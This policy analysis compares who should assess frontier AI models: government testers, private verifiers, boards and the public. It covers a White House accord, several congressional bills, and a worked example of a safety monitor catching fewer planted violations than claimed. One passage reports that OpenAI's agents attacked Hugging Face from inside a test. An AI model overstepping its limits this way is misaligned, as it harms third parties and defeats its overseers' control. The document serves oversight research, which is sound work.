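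People who agree that testing should be compulsory still disagree about who should do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensing private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. That is a good reason to pay private specialists to invent tests, but it doesn't explain why officials shouldn't run them once they exist.

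The claim about independence looks weaker after what happened to CAISI in 2026. A government tester is independent of developers, but it may not be free to publish a finding that embarrasses the government. It seems best to have both a state body that can demand access and restrict a model, and private assessors who can tell the public what they found.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

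1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable. Finding out whether a control works usually takes testing, which an evaluator would do. An accounting firm might satisfy the same wording by comparing the company's documents with its policies, and learn very little about whether the control works.

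The accord also has no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* notes that it has no legal weight. Companies don't have to publish the audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out, so only the directors on the committee are guaranteed to see them.

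The change of policy is still notable. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the most likely assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December for putting the accord into practice. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. This order is strange because the auditors could start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The December deadline also leaves little time to negotiate access, and companies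 may hire whoever is available.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to codify these steps in law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials keep the ability to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February.

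### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none of the bills below was law on 5 December 2026.

| Bill | Who would assess | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors for large developers; licensed private verifiers for the largest | Commerce secretary | Introduced in the House on 23 July; revision outlined on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A new regulator, whose approval each advanced model would need | Introduced in the Senate |
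| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, through recommendations that developers would generally have to follow | Introduced in the House on 10 November; in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in particular | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in the House on 23 July; in committee |

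*Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the July version of FRONTIER sorted developers into three groups. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual audit. The largest, about five companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

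The verifiers would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to make that second judgment, which calls for an evidence analyst's skills. Breaching the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

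Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden many state rules, but her November outline would keep state rules that protect people better than the federal ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, had not formally joined the new one by early December.

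*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks SAFE as the strongest of the three main bills, ahead of FRONTIER and MONITOR. Evaluators under SAFE would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they would cover models that the public never sees. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply sooner. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and two Democrats back the bill and set out their plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

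MONITOR comes from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already called for a law that puts independent monitors inside every AI company.

Two of the bills have gaps. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, and possibly 30 more, but the developer could release it if the review wasn't finished by then. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar deadline in another proposal, because such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with them. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it might not cover a repeat of that attack.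 The agents attacked from inside a test, and nearly all of them ran on a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone.

All of these bills have little time left to pass. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both houses, but they have not settled which committees will handle AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

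### What directors can do with the full report

Directors are usually the only readers outside management who can both see the evidence behind a conclusion and order the company to act on it. They can delay a launch, pay for a repair, commission a second assessment or remove a manager who ignored the first one. They can also compare the full report with the redacted version and ask why a passage was removed. Brundage and colleagues would routinely give boards the unredacted report.

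The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For a model that OpenAI uses only internally, there is no release to halt, so the committee's power to require other measures matters more.

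Charnock and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hear serious concerns. The Trust works differently from OpenAI's committee. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power, as Anthropic described it in 2023, is to elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. That power doesn't let them order Anthropic to delay a model, so they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. This could work against a company that ignored its assessors for months, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

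Boards have weaknesses as readers too. Few directors can tell a demanding test from an easy one, and they also have to consider the company's business. They can receive an alarming report and do nothing without anyone outside the company knowing. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish its response to each assessment, which would make it harder to ignore a report unnoticed. They also propose that assessors take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails.

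### What the public can check

Anyone with the skill can test a released model and compare the results with the developer's. Readers can follow an evidence analyst's argument and object to a step, or compare a company's conduct with its published framework. But they have to take almost everything about internal models and monitoring on trust, and they usually can't check that the evaluators tested the version customers get. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". Companies publish test results in their system cards, but often give few details of how they got the results.

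When evaluators specify what they have redacted, readers have to take less on trust. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the public version: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that these omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still had to trust that last claim, but they no longer had to wonder whether METR had removed a failed test. They would have learned almost nothing from a statement that METR had left out some sensitive material. The list would have been more useful in the report itself, because Sato gave it in an online discussion that most readers would never find.

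Such a statement can't cover evidence the assessor never received. Transluce has promised to report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. With both kinds of statement, a reader can distinguish material the assessor saw but withheld from material the company didn't give the assessor. Material the company held back is usually more worrying, because nobody independent has looked at it.

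### Insurers, customers and common misreadings

Insurers want to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be. None of the four roles supplies that directly, though an evidence analyst comes closest. But an insurer can demand to see confidential evidence before it offers cover, which members of the public can't do. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to buy only from frontier developers that have explicit cover for such risks.

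A customer such as a bank or hospital mostly needs to know how a model will behave in its own product. Tests for catastrophic risks don't measure that, so the customer still has to run its own tests. It could also learn from an auditor's report whether the developer keeps its promise to warn customers before changing a model.

| Role | Government | Board | Public | Insurer or customer | Misreading to avoid |
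|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Whether to restrict a model | Whether to delay a launch or repair a safeguard | How much caution a released model calls for | Which uses to exclude | No successful attack in the test means that no attack would work |
| Evidence analyst | Whether to accept a risk report or demand more evidence | Whether to approve the risk report | How far to believe the company's claim about risk | Whether the claim is a sound basis for a price or contract | Agreement with the conclusion confirms the facts behind it |
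| Auditor | Whether to seek a penalty or renew a licence | Which controls to repair, and whom to hold responsible | Whether to believe the company's promises | Whether to require compliance in a contract | A company that complies with its rules is safe |
| Rater | Which companies to question first | Where to catch up with rivals | Which companies to press for change | Which suppliers to look at more closely | The company with the best grade has the safest model |

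### One finding by three routes

Suppose a developer states in its risk report that its monitor catches 95 of every 100 planted violations, but the monitor catches only 60 of every 100 on a new model used solely by the company's engineers. The consequences depend on who discovers the discrepancy.

If an embedded evaluator working on terms like Transluce's plants 100 violations in the second week and 40 get through, the engineers find out that afternoon and can restrict the model the same day. The board's committee reads about it in the full report some weeks later, or sooner if the evaluator escalates it. The public never finds out, because the model is internal-only. Transluce's published terms don't provide for telling a government.

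An evidence analyst can't plant violations, so the analyst asks how the company arrived at 95. The engineers had tested the monitor on the same violations they used to build it, which at first shows only that nobody knows the true figure. The analyst asks for a test on new violations, and the company reports a figure of 60. By now the model may have been in use for weeks, and the analyst can't make anybody restrict it. The people who wrote the risk report can correct it. If they don't, the analyst can publicly disagree with its conclusion, provided the contract allows publication. If they correct the report before the analyst publishes, the public may never learn how wrong the first version was unless the analyst lists the objections it dropped after the correction.

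The auditor is the last to report, because audits don't begin in Illinois until 2028. The company's framework requires the monitor to catch at least 90 in 100, so an auditor who repeats the check would report a material deviation. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. Only the audit leads to an official who can punish the company. But audits are annual, so the public might not hear about a failure that began in January until the following January, and a penalty wouldn't shut the model down. The auditor also checks against the company's own threshold, so the monitor would have passed if the framework had required only 50 in 100.

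Under the SAFE bill, the embedded evaluator would work for the government, so the quickest of these routes would reach someone outside the company with the power to act. Companies and assessors could agree to something similar now. An evaluator who found a fault this serious would tell the board's committee and a named official within days. The public would hear after a fixed period for repairs, which is how security researchers often handle software flaws. The agreement would have to cover internal-only models, or this finding would still stay inside the company.
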